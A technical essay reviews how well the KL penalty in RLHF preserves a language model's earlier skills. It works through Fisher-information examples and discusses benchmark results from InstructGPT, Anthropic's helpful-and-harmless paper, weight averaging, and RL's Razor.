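The policy that knows mathematics and forgets French is an extreme case, and real drift spreads through the weights that tasks share. For small changes, there is a simple formula for how much. Write Δθ for the change in the model's weights. The KL is zero when nothing has changed, and since it can't go below zero, its slope there is also zero. The first term that matters is therefore quadratic:

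KL ≈ ½ Δθᵀ F Δθ

F is the Fisher information matrix. Its diagonal entry for a weight is the average squared slope of the log probability of the model's tokens with respect to that weight. The entry is large if a small change in the weight would noticeably alter the replies. The average is over one task's prompts, so each task has its own F. Luo and colleagues use this approximation for the prior-task KL. To this order, forward and reverse KL are the same.

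Take a model with two weights. The new task depends mostly on the first and the old task mostly on the second:

F_new = diag(100, 0.01)

F_old = diag(0.01, 100)

Suppose training changes the weights by Δθ = (0.01, 0.5). Then

KL on the new task ≈ ½ (100 · 0.01² + 0.01 · 0.5²) = 0.006 nats

KL on the old task ≈ ½ (0.01 · 0.01² + 100 · 0.5²) = 12.5 nats

The policy's KL from the reference is 2,000 times as large on the old task as on the new one. With β = 0.05, the usual penalty, computed on the new task's prompts, is about 0.0003. If the penalty used the old task's KL, it would be about 0.6.

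It might seem odd for training to move the second weight so far when it barely matters to the new task, but the penalty encourages exactly that. Let g₁ and g₂ be the slopes of the new task's reward with respect to the two weights. Maximising the reward gain minus the penalty gives a change in each weight of

Δθ_k = g_k / (β · F_new,k)

where F_new,k is the diagonal entry for weight k. With β = 0.05, slopes of 0.05 and 0.00025 produce exactly the change in the example. The reward depends 200 times less on the second weight, but the second weight moves 50 times as far, because moving it costs almost nothing on the new task's prompts. A small, accidental advantage for the reward is enough to push a weight a long way if the training prompts are insensitive to it.

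Real training is unlikely to go this far. Runs stop before they reach the optimum, and large models probably don't divide tasks between weights so neatly. A KL of 12.5 nats is also too large for the quadratic formula to be accurate, so it shows only that the drift is large. Still, the example shows that there is no fixed ratio between the two KLs. If training had moved only the first weight, the old task's KL would have been 10,000 times *smaller* than the new task's.

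Some methods put the old task's Fisher matrix into the penalty. Elastic weight consolidation (2017) penalises the squared change in each weight in proportion to its diagonal entry in F_old. Rannen Triki and colleagues note that this requires storing a set of numbers comparable in size to the model. Estimating the entries also requires old-task data. Luo and colleagues avoid both requirements by protecting the weights that moved most during earlier training, on the theory that weights with large Fisher entries tend to move further.

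### Whether the two drifts move together

Shared weights can also help limit drift on other tasks. If the new and old tasks rely on the same weights to a similar degree, F_old is roughly a multiple of F_new, so keeping the training-prompt KL small keeps the prior-task KL small too. Whether this holds for real models has to be tested. *RL's Razor* reports that KL on the new task does predict forgetting on unrelated benchmarks, though it doesn't settle the mechanism. Lambert calls the result surprising because the KL is measured on the new task's inputs. *RL's Razor* also argues that using the new task is practical, because a general-purpose model has too many earlier tasks to measure drift on all of them.

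A correlation of this kind is weaker than a bound. In the model with two weights, suppose several runs move in the same direction and stop at different points. A run that goes half as far, to (0.005, 0.25), has a KL of about 0.0016 nats on the new task and 3.1 on the old one, each a quarter of its earlier value. Across these runs the two KLs would correlate perfectly, even though the KL on the old task is always about 2,000 times the KL on the new one. A developer could use that correlation to predict forgetting in another similar run. But a different training task might move the weights in a different direction, and the same training-prompt KL could then come with much more or much less forgetting.

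There is some evidence that reinforcement learning moves weights in consistent directions. Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *The Path Not Taken*, compared five models that different developers had trained from the same 1.5-billion-parameter starting point, with different data and algorithms. When they compared two runs, 55–60% of the weights in one layer that changed in either run changed in both, compared with 37–47% expected by chance. They argue that each update is small in KL terms, even without a reference penalty, and that the pretrained model's structure steers updates into directions that have relatively little effect on its behaviour. If those directions also have little effect on old tasks, forgetting should be mild. But the overlap doesn't show that the changes are harmless to any particular old skill.

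Shared weights can also carry improvements from one task to another. *Why Reinforcement Fine-Tuning Enables MLLMs Preserve Prior Knowledge Better* (2025), which studies models that handle both images and text, separates a training example's effect on old knowledge into size and direction. An update in a helpful direction makes the old answers more likely. This may partly explain why science scores rose when Shah and colleagues trained models on mathematics. KL measures both improvements like this and losses as drift.

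Other evidence suggests that measured drift depends a good deal on which tasks are used to measure it. In *Representation Drift in Continual Learning*, Wu (2026) trained a large language model on seven tasks in a row by supervised learning, using three ways of storing the new knowledge. The first updated only a lookup table attached to the model, the second kept training a single small set of added weights (a LoRA adapter), and the third trained a new adapter for each task and merged it into the model. Wu then measured how far the model's internal representations had moved, both on general mathematics and code and on the tasks it had learned.

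Forgetting on the earlier tasks followed drift on each task's own inputs, with a rank correlation of 0.85, and 0.71 in a second model, Llama-3-8B. Drift on the general mathematics inputs was a poor guide to forgetting. The table method changed the representations on those inputs by only 26%, compared with 64% for the merged adapters and 97% for the single adapter. But it lost as much on the earlier tasks as the single adapter did, and the merged adapters retained those tasks best.

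Wu's experiment involved no reinforcement learning and measured changes in representations, not KL, so it doesn't contradict *RL's Razor*. Wu's general inputs also came from neither the old tasks nor the new ones, so the two papers compare different things. But in Wu's experiment, ranking methods by their drift on convenient inputs clearly gave the wrong order.

A developer with a list of skills to protect can measure prior-task KL directly. Luo and colleagues sampled prompts from each earlier task, generated replies with the old policy, and averaged the per-token KL over those replies. This requires prompts and a saved copy of the old model, but no extra training. If the old prompts are no longer available, the saved copy may be able to generate substitutes. *Forgetting in Language Models* (2026) demonstrates this with a very small model trained on arithmetic and digit sorting.

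## RLHF runs that varied the penalty and measured benchmark scores

The most direct way to measure how well the penalty preserves existing skills is to train the same model with several values of β and run the same benchmarks on each version. Few groups have done this in RLHF with a learned reward model. The most thorough attempt is in the 2022 InstructGPT paper, on models that OpenAI has since replaced. Smaller experiments since then, the latest from 2026, have also found that the usual penalty recovers only part of the performance lost during RLHF.

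### What RLHF did to GPT-3's scores

Ouyang and colleagues saw clear drops on several public benchmarks. SQuADv2 consists of questions about a passage, some of which the passage doesn't answer. DROP questions require counting, sorting or arithmetic over the facts in a passage. Both are scored by F1, which measures how many words the model's answer shares with the correct one. The model also translates 1,500 French sentences into English, scored by BLEU, which measures overlap with a reference translation. In HellaSwag, the model picks the most sensible ending for a short description, and in RTE it decides whether a passage implies a statement. The table gives scores out of 100 for the 175-billion-parameter models, with solved examples in the prompt (the "few-shot" setting).

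| Benchmark | GPT-3 | SFT model | PPO | PPO-ptx |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQuADv2 | 69.75 | 65.90 | 51.95 | 69.93 |
| DROP | 35.27 | 35.85 | 27.78 | 33.34 |
| French to English | 39.93 | 35.07 | 26.58 | 36.76 |
| HellaSwag | 79.1 | 74.1 | 75.9 | 82.0 |
| RTE | 61.4 | 70.0 | 71.1 | 76.5 |

The PPO column shows RLHF with the KL penalty alone, at β = 0.02. PPO lost 17.8 points on SQuADv2, 7.5 on DROP and 13.4 on translation. PPO-ptx, which adds the pretraining mix, recovered all of the loss on SQuADv2 and about three quarters of it on the other two. PPO did beat GPT-3 on RTE, though that test has only 277 questions.

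Supervised fine-tuning had already changed some of these scores. The SFT model was 3.9 points below GPT-3 on SQuADv2, 4.9 below on translation and 5.0 below on HellaSwag, and about level on DROP. The difference between the PPO and SFT columns does not isolate the effect of reinforcement learning, because PPO did not start from that SFT model. Ouyang and colleagues trained the SFT model in the table for 16 passes over the example replies. For the PPO starting point, they trained GPT-3 for only two passes and mixed in 10% pretraining text, because this helped PPO.

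The difference matters a lot for the smallest model, with 1.3 billion parameters. In a separate experiment on long training runs, this model began reinforcement learning with better scores than GPT-3 on both SQuADv2 and DROP. So reinforcement learning lowered the scores at this size, even though the reference policy still had the skills. In the main comparison, supervised training appears to have caused nearly all of the decline, because GPT-3 scored 58.9 on SQuADv2, the SFT version 46.6 and the PPO version 48.1.

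Some of the measured losses probably come from changes in answer format. Without solved examples in the prompt, GPT-3 scored 27.5 on DROP and the SFT model only 15.8. With examples, the SFT model matched GPT-3, so it could still do the task once the prompt made clear that the answer should be a few words long. The scoring program cut each reply at the first line break and compared it with a short answer, which lowers the score of a model that has learned to answer in full sentences. The PPO model, however, was still 7.5 points below GPT-3 on DROP even with examples, so it had lost either some reading ability or some ability to pick up a pattern from its prompt.

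### Raising β a hundredfold

Ouyang and colleagues then tested whether a stronger KL penalty would have been enough without the pretraining mix. They trained the 1.3-billion-parameter model with coefficients evenly spaced on a logarithmic scale up to β = 2.0, a hundred times their default. They also used pretrained GPT-3 as the reference, so the penalty pulled towards the model whose scores they wanted to recover.

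Scores on SQuADv2 and DROP never fully recovered, even at β = 2.0, and the reward on held-out prompts fell significantly as β became large.

Under InstructGPT's reward model, labelers are expected to prefer a reply that scores 1 point higher than another by odds of about 2.7 to 1. In the optimal policy, that gap would multiply the odds of the higher-scoring reply over the other by e⁵⁰ at β = 0.02, but only by e^0.5, or about 1.65, at β = 2. A policy that fully optimised the penalised objective at β = 2 would therefore differ only mildly from GPT-3 on the training prompts.

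One explanation is that the policy never reached that optimum. It started from the fine-tuned model, not from GPT-3, so the penalty had to undo earlier training within 256,000 replies (500 batches of 512). The other explanation is that the training prompts differed from the old tasks. Generation and brainstorming made up 57% of the prompts in the company's sample of customer requests, while questions about a supplied text made up 2.6%. Ouyang and colleagues favoured this explanation and concluded that the pretraining data distribution was critical for keeping the pretrained model's capabilities.

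Their remark that the original reference gave similar results also supports it. With the starting model as reference, the penalty starts at zero, and a large β only has to keep the policy where it is. The small starting model did well on both tests, so incomplete training wouldn't explain a loss in that case. However, their full set of scores is for the GPT-3 reference.

The penalty did improve labelers' ratings of the model's replies, even when the pretraining mix was already there to counter forgetting. In runs with the mix, labelers preferred a β of 0.01 to 0.02 and gave poor ratings at both 0 and 2. With β = 0 the policy was presumably free to exploit the reward model, and with β = 2 it could hardly learn from it.

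### Mixing in pretraining text

The pretraining mix adds a term to the objective:

average reward − β · KL( π || π_ref ) + γ · E over pretraining text x of [ log π(x) ]

The last term is the ordinary next-token objective. For each small batch, the training code computes the reinforcement learning gradient and the gradient on pretraining text, multiplies the second by γ, and adds the two. Ouyang and colleagues set γ to 27.8 and used eight pretraining examples for every reinforcement learning reply, or about two million in a full run.

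This term is also a kind of KL penalty, because the average log probability that the policy assigns to pretraining text equals a constant minus KL(pretraining text || policy). Raising that log probability therefore lowers a forward KL. The usual penalty compares the policy with a frozen model on the policy's own replies to customers' prompts, while the pretraining term compares it with real text similar to what GPT-3 first learned from. If reinforcement learning makes the policy worse at continuing a French sentence with its translation, the loss rises when such a passage appears in the pretraining data.

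On the 1.3-billion-parameter model, a γ of 20 or more reversed the declines in SQuADv2 and DROP scores. Reward on held-out prompts fell somewhat as γ rose, but labelers' ratings hardly changed. A γ of 27.8 worked at all three model sizes. Sensitivity to γ varied across tests, so a value chosen on two reading benchmarks may not suit other skills.

Ouyang and colleagues note that PPO-ptx still trailed GPT-3 on DROP, SQuADv2 and translation. On SQuADv2, it trailed only when the prompt had no solved examples, scoring 59.9 against GPT-3's 64.3. On DROP without examples, PPO-ptx scored 15.2, only slightly better than plain PPO's 13.1 and far below GPT-3's 27.5.

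PPO-ptx also reversed some of RLHF's gains on TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions that invite common misconceptions. With a plain question-and-answer prompt, the 1.3-billion-parameter GPT-3 gave answers that were both true and informative 19% of the time, compared with 52% for PPO and 29% for PPO-ptx. At 175 billion parameters, the difference between the two methods was much smaller. GPT-3 scored 25%, PPO 75% and PPO-ptx 69%. A term that pulls the policy towards internet text also pulls it towards the mistakes in that text, and the small model was evidently less able to satisfy both objectives.

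Even the pretraining mix seems to have slowed forgetting without fully stopping it. Ouyang and colleagues used the mix to train the small model for 512,000 replies instead of 256,000, with three random seeds. Its scores on DROP and SQuADv2 started above GPT-3's, fell during training, and ended slightly below. If scores keep falling as training continues, a benchmark score for a given β and γ means little without the number of training steps.

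### Averaging weights with the starting model

In *Mitigating the Alignment Tax of RLHF*, Lin, Lin and colleagues (2023) ran the most thorough comparison of remedies for skill loss from that period outside OpenAI. Their main model was OpenLLaMA-3B, an open 3-billion-parameter model that is now well out of date. They chose it partly because its pretraining data is public. They first fine-tuned it on shared ChatGPT conversations, then ran RLHF on Anthropic's public helpfulness and harmlessness data.

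Lin and colleagues tested three groups of old skills: common-sense questions (ARC Easy and Challenge, RACE and PIQA), reading comprehension (SQuAD and DROP) and translation from French. They measured forgetting relative to the supervised fine-tuned model, not the base model, so their results leave out any skills lost during supervised training. As the reward rose during RLHF, translation and reading comprehension scores fell steadily. Common-sense scores rose at first and then fell, so a test at an early checkpoint would have found no forgetting on those questions.

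For PPO, they compared KL coefficients of 0.05, 0.1 and 0.2. A larger penalty reduced forgetting, though only partly, and lowered the reward. They set these results against weight averaging, which needs no change to training. The developer takes the weights θ₀ from before RLHF and θ from after it, and uses

(1 − a) · θ₀ + a · θ

with a between 0 and 1. Varying a gives a range of models between the two, some with more reward and some with more of the old skills. At a given level of reward, the averaged models kept much more of the old skills than the models with a stronger KL penalty did.

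Lin and colleagues argue that averaging works better because the two sets of weights rely on partly different features of the input, and averaging combines those features where the old and new tasks overlap. In support, they found that averaging only the lower layers improved both reward and old-task scores.

The quadratic approximation used earlier for drift in shared weights suggests another reason, which concerns the penalty more than the averaging. In the example with two weights, the training prompts are sensitive to the first weight and the old task is sensitive to the second. If training has run to its optimum, doubling β halves the change in both weights, just as averaging halfway would. Before that point the two remedies differ. Under plain gradient ascent, after a total step size s (the learning rate times the number of steps), the change in weight k is

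Δθ_k = g_k / (β · F_new,k) · ( 1 − exp(−β · F_new,k · s) )

where g_k is the slope of the reward with respect to that weight and F_new,k is the sensitivity of the training prompts to it. When F_new,k is tiny, this is close to g_k · s, and β drops out. Using the earlier numbers and s = 100:

| Run | Change in weight 1 | Change in weight 2 | KL on new task (nats) | KL on old task (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
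| β = 0.05 | 0.0100 | 0.0244 | 0.0050 | 0.030 |
| β = 0.1 | 0.0050 | 0.0238 | 0.0013 | 0.028 |
| β = 0.05, then averaged halfway | 0.0050 | 0.0122 | 0.0013 | 0.007 |

Doubling β and averaging halfway reduce reward by about the same amount and give the same KL on the training prompts. But doubling β barely changes the drift on the old task, while averaging cuts it to a quarter. This is only an illustration, since real optimisers rescale their steps and real networks have billions of weights, but it shows how a penalty can lower the logged KL and do almost nothing to preserve an old skill.

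Lin and colleagues also tried replaying pretraining text, the idea behind PPO-ptx, but replaced PPO with rejection sampling, which trains the model on the best of 32 of its own replies to each prompt. With up to four times as much replayed text as RLHF data, replay did better than averaging on reading comprehension but worse on common sense and translation. They attribute this to the replayed text being a very small sample of the 1.2-trillion-token pretraining set, so that some abilities hardly appeared in the sample. This fits the InstructGPT results fairly well, where mixing in pretraining text restored SQuADv2 best. Replay also needs the pretraining data, which the developers of most open models don't release.

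Lin and colleagues found that PPO was unstable when the KL coefficient β was below 0.05. Across more than 20 runs, training collapsed before the reward peaked, and the model began refusing to answer or stopping mid-sentence. They therefore had no usable run with a weaker penalty or none, and can't say how much forgetting a coefficient of 0.05 had already prevented. For their final setting, they ran three seeds and kept the best model, which hides how much the results varied by chance.

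### Gains at Anthropic with almost no penalty

Bai, Jones and colleagues at Anthropic reported a contrasting result in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022), published the same year as InstructGPT. They used PPO without mixing in pretraining data and set β = 0.001, a twentieth of OpenAI's coefficient. Their large models improved on most benchmarks.

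"Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback" used a KL coefficient of 0.001 and reported that the penalty had very little effect and "might actually be wholly unnecessary". The KL to the initial policy was typically below 100 nats, so the penalty was typically below 0.1. The reward is on the scale of log odds, where a difference of 0.1 means that people should prefer one reply to another 52.5% of the time instead of 50%.

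Bai and colleagues also found that reward rose roughly in proportion to the square root of the KL for much of training. They explain this with the same quadratic approximation, in which the KL grows with the square of a small change in the policy. The reward grows in direct proportion to the change, because the starting policy hasn't been optimised for reward and so isn't at a peak. Doubling the gain in reward therefore takes about four times the KL.

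The relation also shows when a penalty starts to matter. If the gain in reward is c · √KL, the penalised objective c · √KL − β · KL is highest at

KL = ( c / 2β )²

Suppose a KL of 100 nats brings a gain of 2, so c = 0.2. The best KL is then 25 nats with β = 0.02 and 10,000 nats with β = 0.001. A run that ends below 100 nats is far below the KL at which the weaker penalty would stop further drift. The learning rate and the length of the run, not β, determined how far these policies drifted.

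Bai and colleagues conjecture that in this square-root region, RLHF mostly concentrates the model on some of its existing behaviours and teaches it little that is new. If they are right, the skills at risk are the ones RLHF doesn't favour. The square-root relation connects KL only with reward, so it can't be used to predict a benchmark score.

"Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback" reports RLHF runs on models of seven sizes, from 13 million to 52 billion parameters, tested on MMLU, Lambada, HellaSwag, OpenBookQA, two versions of ARC and TriviaQA. Without solved examples in the prompt, the small models lost a lot of accuracy, while those with 13 and 52 billion parameters beat the plain language models on every test except TriviaQA. With solved examples, the large models did about as well on average as before RLHF.

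The comparison on code in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* is the paper's closest test of a skill that RLHF didn't train. Models that had learned from Python code on GitHub went through the usual RLHF on conversations, which contained almost no code. On HumanEval, where the model fills in the body of a Python function, the small models again got worse and the large ones better. The 52-billion-parameter model improved at every number of attempts tested, from 1 to 100. The gain at 100 attempts is reassuring, because a policy that had lost its rarer ways of solving problems would be expected to do worse there. The gains were modest, though, and giving the original code model a few examples in its prompt worked slightly better than RLHF.

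Model size alone can't reconcile Anthropic's results with OpenAI's. InstructGPT's largest model lost the *most* under plain PPO:

| Change from GPT-3 to PPO | 1.3 billion | 6 billion | 175 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| SQuADv2 | −10.8 | −10.0 | −17.8 |
| DROP | −3.8 | −3.0 | −7.5 |
| French to English | −9.7 | −5.5 | −13.4 |

The strength of the penalty can't explain the difference between InstructGPT's and Anthropic's results either, since Anthropic used the weaker penalty and had the better scores. The choice of tests probably explains part of it. InstructGPT's worst losses were on tasks where the model writes an answer and a program compares its wording with a reference answer. Most of Anthropic's tests were multiple choice, with the options written out in the prompt, and Bai and colleagues found that this format helped large models and hurt small ones. TriviaQA, the one test on which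 their large models did not improve, asks for a written answer.

Anthropic also used more training prompts than InstructGPT, with 137,000 from its conversations and 369,000 written by a language model, compared with 31,000. Its small models were at a disadvantage because nearly all the human comparisons were of replies from 52-billion-parameter models, which are very different from what a small model would write. Bai and colleagues didn't report benchmark scores for different values of β, so their work shows that a large model can keep its scores with almost no KL penalty, but not how a stronger penalty would have affected them.

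### A test on Llama 3 from 2026

*Clipping-Free Policy Optimization for Large Language Models* (Çağatan, Akgün and colleagues, 2026) compares runs that used the OpenRLHF library's KL coefficient of 0.0001 with runs that had no KL penalty. The runs trained an SFT version of Llama-3-8B, a 2024 model, against a learned reward model, with OpenRLHF's default settings. They used RLOO, an algorithm that scores each reply relative to the other replies to the same prompt. The table gives accuracy in percent.

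| Test | SFT model | RLOO, β = 0 | RLOO, β = 0.0001 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Challenge | 52.5 | 37.4 | 38.2 |
| GSM8K | 76.2 | 68.3 | 81.3 |
| HellaSwag | 58.4 | 40.8 | 43.5 |
| MMLU | 62.7 | 62.4 | 62.6 |
| TruthfulQA | 40.1 | 40.6 | 39.2 |
| Winogrande | 71.9 | 53.5 | 53.6 |
| Average | 60.3 | 50.5 | 53.1 |

RLHF without a penalty lowered scores by 9.8 points on average, and adding the penalty reduced that loss by 2.6 points. Nearly all of the improvement came from GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, where the penalised model scored higher than the SFT model. On the other five tests, the average loss was 10.2 points without the penalty and 9.7 with it. GSM8K has 1,319 questions, so the 13-point gap there between the models trained with and without the penalty is far too large to come from the choice of questions, but it could still come from random variation between training runs.

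The penalty also did little to preserve the model's ability to follow precise instructions. On IFEval, which checks requests such as a minimum number of words, the SFT model scored 59.6. After RLHF, the score was 44.1 without the penalty and 47.0 with it.

This experiment can't show much about the KL penalty in general because the coefficient was so small. At a drift of 100 nats, β = 0.0001 lowers the reward by only 0.01. The experiment does show that the default coefficient in a widely used library gave little protection on three of the four tests where RLHF without a penalty caused a real loss.

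Scores fell on ARC, HellaSwag and Winogrande, while MMLU barely moved. Evaluators usually score the first three by checking which of several written endings the model finds most probable, whereas MMLU usually needs only the letter of the right option. Bai and colleagues warned in 2022 that RLHF narrows a model's range of likely outputs, so even correct answers in a rigid format can get a low probability. Some of the drop on Llama 3 may therefore come from losing the ability to judge ordinary text as a base model would, rather than from losing knowledge.

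Çağatan and colleagues were mainly interested in a different change, to the way the algorithm limits each update. PPO's clipping removes the incentive for large changes but doesn't pull a token's probability back once it has moved too far. Their method, CFPO, replaces clipping with

r · A − |A| / (2ε) · (r − 1)²

where r is the token's probability under the current policy divided by its probability under the policy that wrote the reply, A is how much better or worse the reply was than its alternatives, and ε sets the size of the allowed change. The squared term pulls r back towards the allowed range whenever an update goes too far.

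With this change and no KL penalty, the average score was 57.2, compared with 50.5 for RLOO. Adding the penalty raised it only to 57.7. The IFEval score was 54.2 without the penalty and 55.6 with it. The models also did about as well as RLOO's on two of the three tests of reply quality and better on the third, which corrects for length. So changing the update rule recovered more than twice as much of the average score as the default penalty did.

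This is a little surprising, because a limit on each update doesn't restrict the total distance from the reference. The runs were probably short enough that a policy that moved more slowly also ended up closer to the reference. Under CFPO, reward rose gradually throughout training and replies stayed about the same length. Under RLOO, reward rose quickly and replies grew longer. The paper's KL curves compare consecutive policies, so they don't show how far each run ended from the SFT model.

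### What recent sweeps leave out

Other recent RLHF work varies the KL coefficient without measuring whether models keep their existing skills. *KL-Regularised Q-Learning* (2025) compared its own algorithm with PPO across a range of coefficients, using Pythia-1B for summarisation and single-turn dialogue. It evaluated the trade-off between reward and KL, and how often another language model preferred the replies. Ackermann and colleagues also used Pythia-1B, with a "gold" reward model, to test how often to reset the reference. In runs of 1,500 steps, resetting less often gave a better trade-off between gold reward and KL. These results are useful for choosing β, but a model could do well on these measures and still have lost an existing skill such as translation.

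Developers of stronger models test a wider range of skills, but usually without varying β. *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models* (2026) replaced 5% of a reinforcement learning run's data with examples meant to train good character traits. The resulting model scored 76.2% on GPQA's science questions, against 71.5% for an equally long run without those examples, and 30.5% against 23.4% on SWE-Bench Pro, a test of fixing real software. These benchmarks are much closer than SQuADv2 to what people now want from a model. But comparing two reinforcement learning runs can't show what either one lost from its starting point, or whether a KL penalty helped.

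The closest thing to a positive result for the penalty comes from outside RLHF itself. *APO* (2025) trained a vision-language model to reason using GRPO, with and without the KL term. Without the term, the model's reasoning improved faster at first, but its performance later began to fall. With it, the model scored lower on reasoning but consistently higher on general benchmarks.

### How much a sweep can settle

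Varying β, the penalty coefficient, can show that a stronger penalty isn't enough to preserve skills, at least for one model and one set of training prompts. The InstructGPT experiment is strong evidence of this because it raised β to a hundred times the default, and benchmark scores still didn't fully recover even as the reward fell. It is much harder to show that the penalty preserves skills. If scores hold up at some β, the same model might have kept them with no penalty, as Anthropic's large models nearly did, or the benchmarks might not have covered the skills it lost.

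β is also a poor measure of how far a model has moved. Ziegler and colleagues had already found that runs with the same coefficient could end at quite different KL values, so a plot of benchmark scores against β mixes the effect of drift with the effect of chance. Several seeds for each coefficient would help to separate them, but Lin and colleagues kept only the best of their three. Most sweeps also use a single reference policy, which makes it hard to tell a weak penalty from a poor reference.

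The coefficient sweeps that report old-task scores also cover only small models, of 1.3, 3 and 8 billion parameters. InstructGPT's old-task scores fell most at 175 billion parameters, where Ouyang and colleagues didn't repeat the sweep. I would expect larger models to have more capacity to learn new behaviour without overwriting old behaviour, but the InstructGPT scores don't support this.

Better small-scale evidence would take little compute to gather. A run in *KL-Regularised Q-Learning* took about five hours on four A100 GPUs. Training with five KL coefficients and three seeds each would take about 75 hours on the same machine, and testing the 15 finished models on translation, reading and arithmetic would add little time.

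## Experiments that plot forgetting against measured KL

β is a poor guide to how far a model has moved, so several groups have measured the KL directly. They train one model in many ways, record the KL between the starting model and each trained copy, and test how much of the old skill remains. If forgetting follows KL closely whatever the training method, that is a good argument for keeping KL low, with a penalty or by other means.

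### Learning new tasks without a penalty

In the best-known experiment of this kind, *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal taught copies of Qwen 2.5 3B-Instruct, a small model from 2024, one new task each, either mathematics, chemistry questions or calling software tools. Some copies learned by supervised fine-tuning on example answers, which stronger models (DeepSeek R1 and GPT-4o) wrote for mathematics and chemistry. Other copies learned by GRPO without a KL penalty, with a reward of 1 for a correct result and 0 for a wrong one.

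Shenfeld and colleagues tested every trained model on six benchmarks unrelated to the training: HellaSwag, TruthfulQA, MMLU, IFEval, HumanEval and Winogrande, a test of resolving ambiguous pronouns. Any method forgets less if it learns less, so they trained dozens of models with different learning rates, batch sizes and schedules, and compared the best old-task scores each method could reach at a given accuracy on the new task.

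Scores on the old tasks stayed nearly flat as the new skill improved with GRPO, but fell with supervised training. They fell most steeply when the new skill was mathematics, where even small gains came with a sharp loss on the old tasks. A model that controls a robot arm showed the same contrast when it was trained to pick up a can and then tested on opening and closing drawers.

Changes in answer format could explain some of the lost points, so the researchers also compared the models' internal representations. They gave each model random Wikipedia paragraphs and measured which paragraphs it represented as similar. On a scale where 1 means no change from the starting model, the GRPO model scored 0.94 and a supervised model with similar new-task accuracy scored 0.56.

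### One curve for forgetting

The central claim of *RL's Razor*, which it calls an empirical forgetting law, is that the forward KL, KL(base || trained), predicts how much a model forgets on other tasks. Here, base is the model before the new training. The KL is averaged over prompts from the new task, so measuring it requires no data from the old tasks.

Most of the evidence comes from a toy problem, because training hundreds of language models until they stop improving is too expensive. Shenfeld and colleagues first trained a small network on two tasks together. One was to classify pictures of clothing. The other was to look at a handwritten digit and name any digit with the same parity, so 0, 2, 4, 6 and 8 were all correct answers for a picture of a 4. They then trained the network further on the digits alone and measured how its accuracy on clothing changed. Including checkpoints, they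 had about 500 models for each training method.

When they plotted forgetting against KL, supervised and reinforcement learning runs fell on one curve. A quadratic fit had an R² of 0.96, meaning that KL accounted for 96% of the variation in forgetting. They fitted the same kind of curve to other measures of change:

| Measure of change | R² |
|---|---|
| Forward KL on the new task | 0.96 |
| Reverse KL on the new task | 0.93 |
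| Total variation distance on the new task | 0.80 |
| Weight change, weighted by the old task's Fisher matrix | 0.58 |
| Change in internal activations (L2) | 0.55 |
| Total weight change (L1) | 0.34 |

This comparison matters because forgetting and almost everything else grow during training, so some correlation is guaranteed. KL correlated with forgetting much more strongly than measures that grow in the same way. The weak result for the Fisher-weighted measure is a little surprising, since under the quadratic approximation it should track drift on the old task. The weights probably moved too far in these runs for the approximation to hold.

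For the language models, the R² was 0.71, so the fit leaves 29% of the variation in forgetting unexplained. The paper attributes this remainder to noise in the estimates of KL and accuracy, which is plausible.

### Changing the labels to change the drift

A correlation between KL and forgetting could arise because some other feature of supervised training causes both. The toy problem allows a better test because one can choose the training labels so that supervised training needs very little drift.

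The network was first trained on labels picked at random from the digits of the right parity. Suppose it gives each even digit a probability of 0.18 and each odd digit 0.02 when shown a picture of an even digit. Training on any of the following sets of labels can make it about 99% accurate. The last column assumes the trained network spreads 1% of its probability evenly over the digits its labels never use, because the forward KL would be infinite if any of those digits had zero probability.

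| Labels for even pictures | KL(base \|\| trained), nats |
|---|---|
| Always 0 | 3.6 |
| 0 or 4, equally often | 2.6 |
| All five even digits, in the base network's proportions | 0.14 |

Shenfeld and colleagues used all three kinds of labels. They call the last kind the oracle because it gives the always-correct answers closest to the base network. The two arbitrary labellings gave different trade-offs between the new and old tasks, but their forgetting fell on the same curve when plotted against KL. With the oracle labels, supervised training caused less forgetting than reinforcement learning did.

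The improvement with oracle labels supports a causal interpretation because the training method stayed the same and only the labels changed. If supervised training were harmful in itself, the oracle labels would not have helped. In a further test, a network trained with supervised learning on a reinforcement-learning model's outputs matched that model's trade-off. The final policy seems to matter more than the training method that produced it.

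The evidence still comes from a three-layer network with ten possible outputs. The equivalent test for a language model is to sample answers from the starting model and fine-tune on the correct ones, since discarding the wrong answers leaves the right ones in their original proportions. Chen, Razin and colleagues ran this test in *Retaining by Doing*, calling it Self-SFT. After Self-SFT on MMLU questions, Llama-3.2-1B lost an average of 34.6 points across other tasks, more than the 28.9 it lost when a much larger model wrote the answers.

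The likely reason is that Self-SFT had at most five answers per prompt and trained on them for two epochs at a fairly high learning rate. A model can memorise those answers instead of learning the distribution they came from. The measured KL was high, at 39, so the result doesn't refute the law, but it shows that training on low-drift data doesn't guarantee low drift.

### Why reinforcement learning drifts so little

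*RL's Razor* offers a theorem to explain why GRPO stayed close to the base model without a KL penalty. With rewards of 0 and 1, a policy-gradient update moves the policy towards the distribution of its own replies with the wrong ones removed. If the policy fully matches that distribution at each step, it ends at whichever always-correct policy has the smallest reverse KL from its starting point.

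The theorem relies heavily on the assumption that the policy fully matches the target at each step. Suppose correct replies A and B have probabilities of 0.4 and 0.2, a wrong reply C has 0.4, and each reply has its own adjustable score. Filtering out C would give A and B probabilities of two thirds and one third, which keeps their ratio of 2 to 1. A gradient step on expected reward instead raises A's score by 0.16 and B's by 0.08 per unit of step size, and lowers C's by 0.24, so A's probability grows relative to B's. Repeated many times, this is the rich-get-richer collapse that *Measuring and Mitigating Solution Mode Collapse in RLVR* describes. The theorem therefore explains why a policy might stay close, but it doesn't guarantee that an unpenalised run will.

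The experimental evidence is stronger. On the chemistry task, Shenfeld and colleagues compared four methods that differ in whether the model trains on its own samples (on-policy data) and whether it is trained away from wrong answers. GRPO does both. A simpler method, 1–0 Reinforce, trains only on the model's own correct answers. SimPO trains the model toward good answers and away from bad ones, using fixed pairs written by other models. Ordinary supervised training does neither. GRPO and 1–0 Reinforce forgot little and had low KL, while the other two forgot more and had higher KL.

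Chen and colleagues reached the same conclusion with a wider range of models. They trained Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 models of 1 to 8 billion parameters on IFEval's instructions, MMLU's general knowledge, or Countdown, a puzzle in which the model combines given numbers to reach a target. After each run they tested the model on the other two tasks, the MATH benchmark and two safety tests. The table shows the results for Llama-3.1-8B, with changes in percentage points. A negative drop means scores on the other tasks improved.

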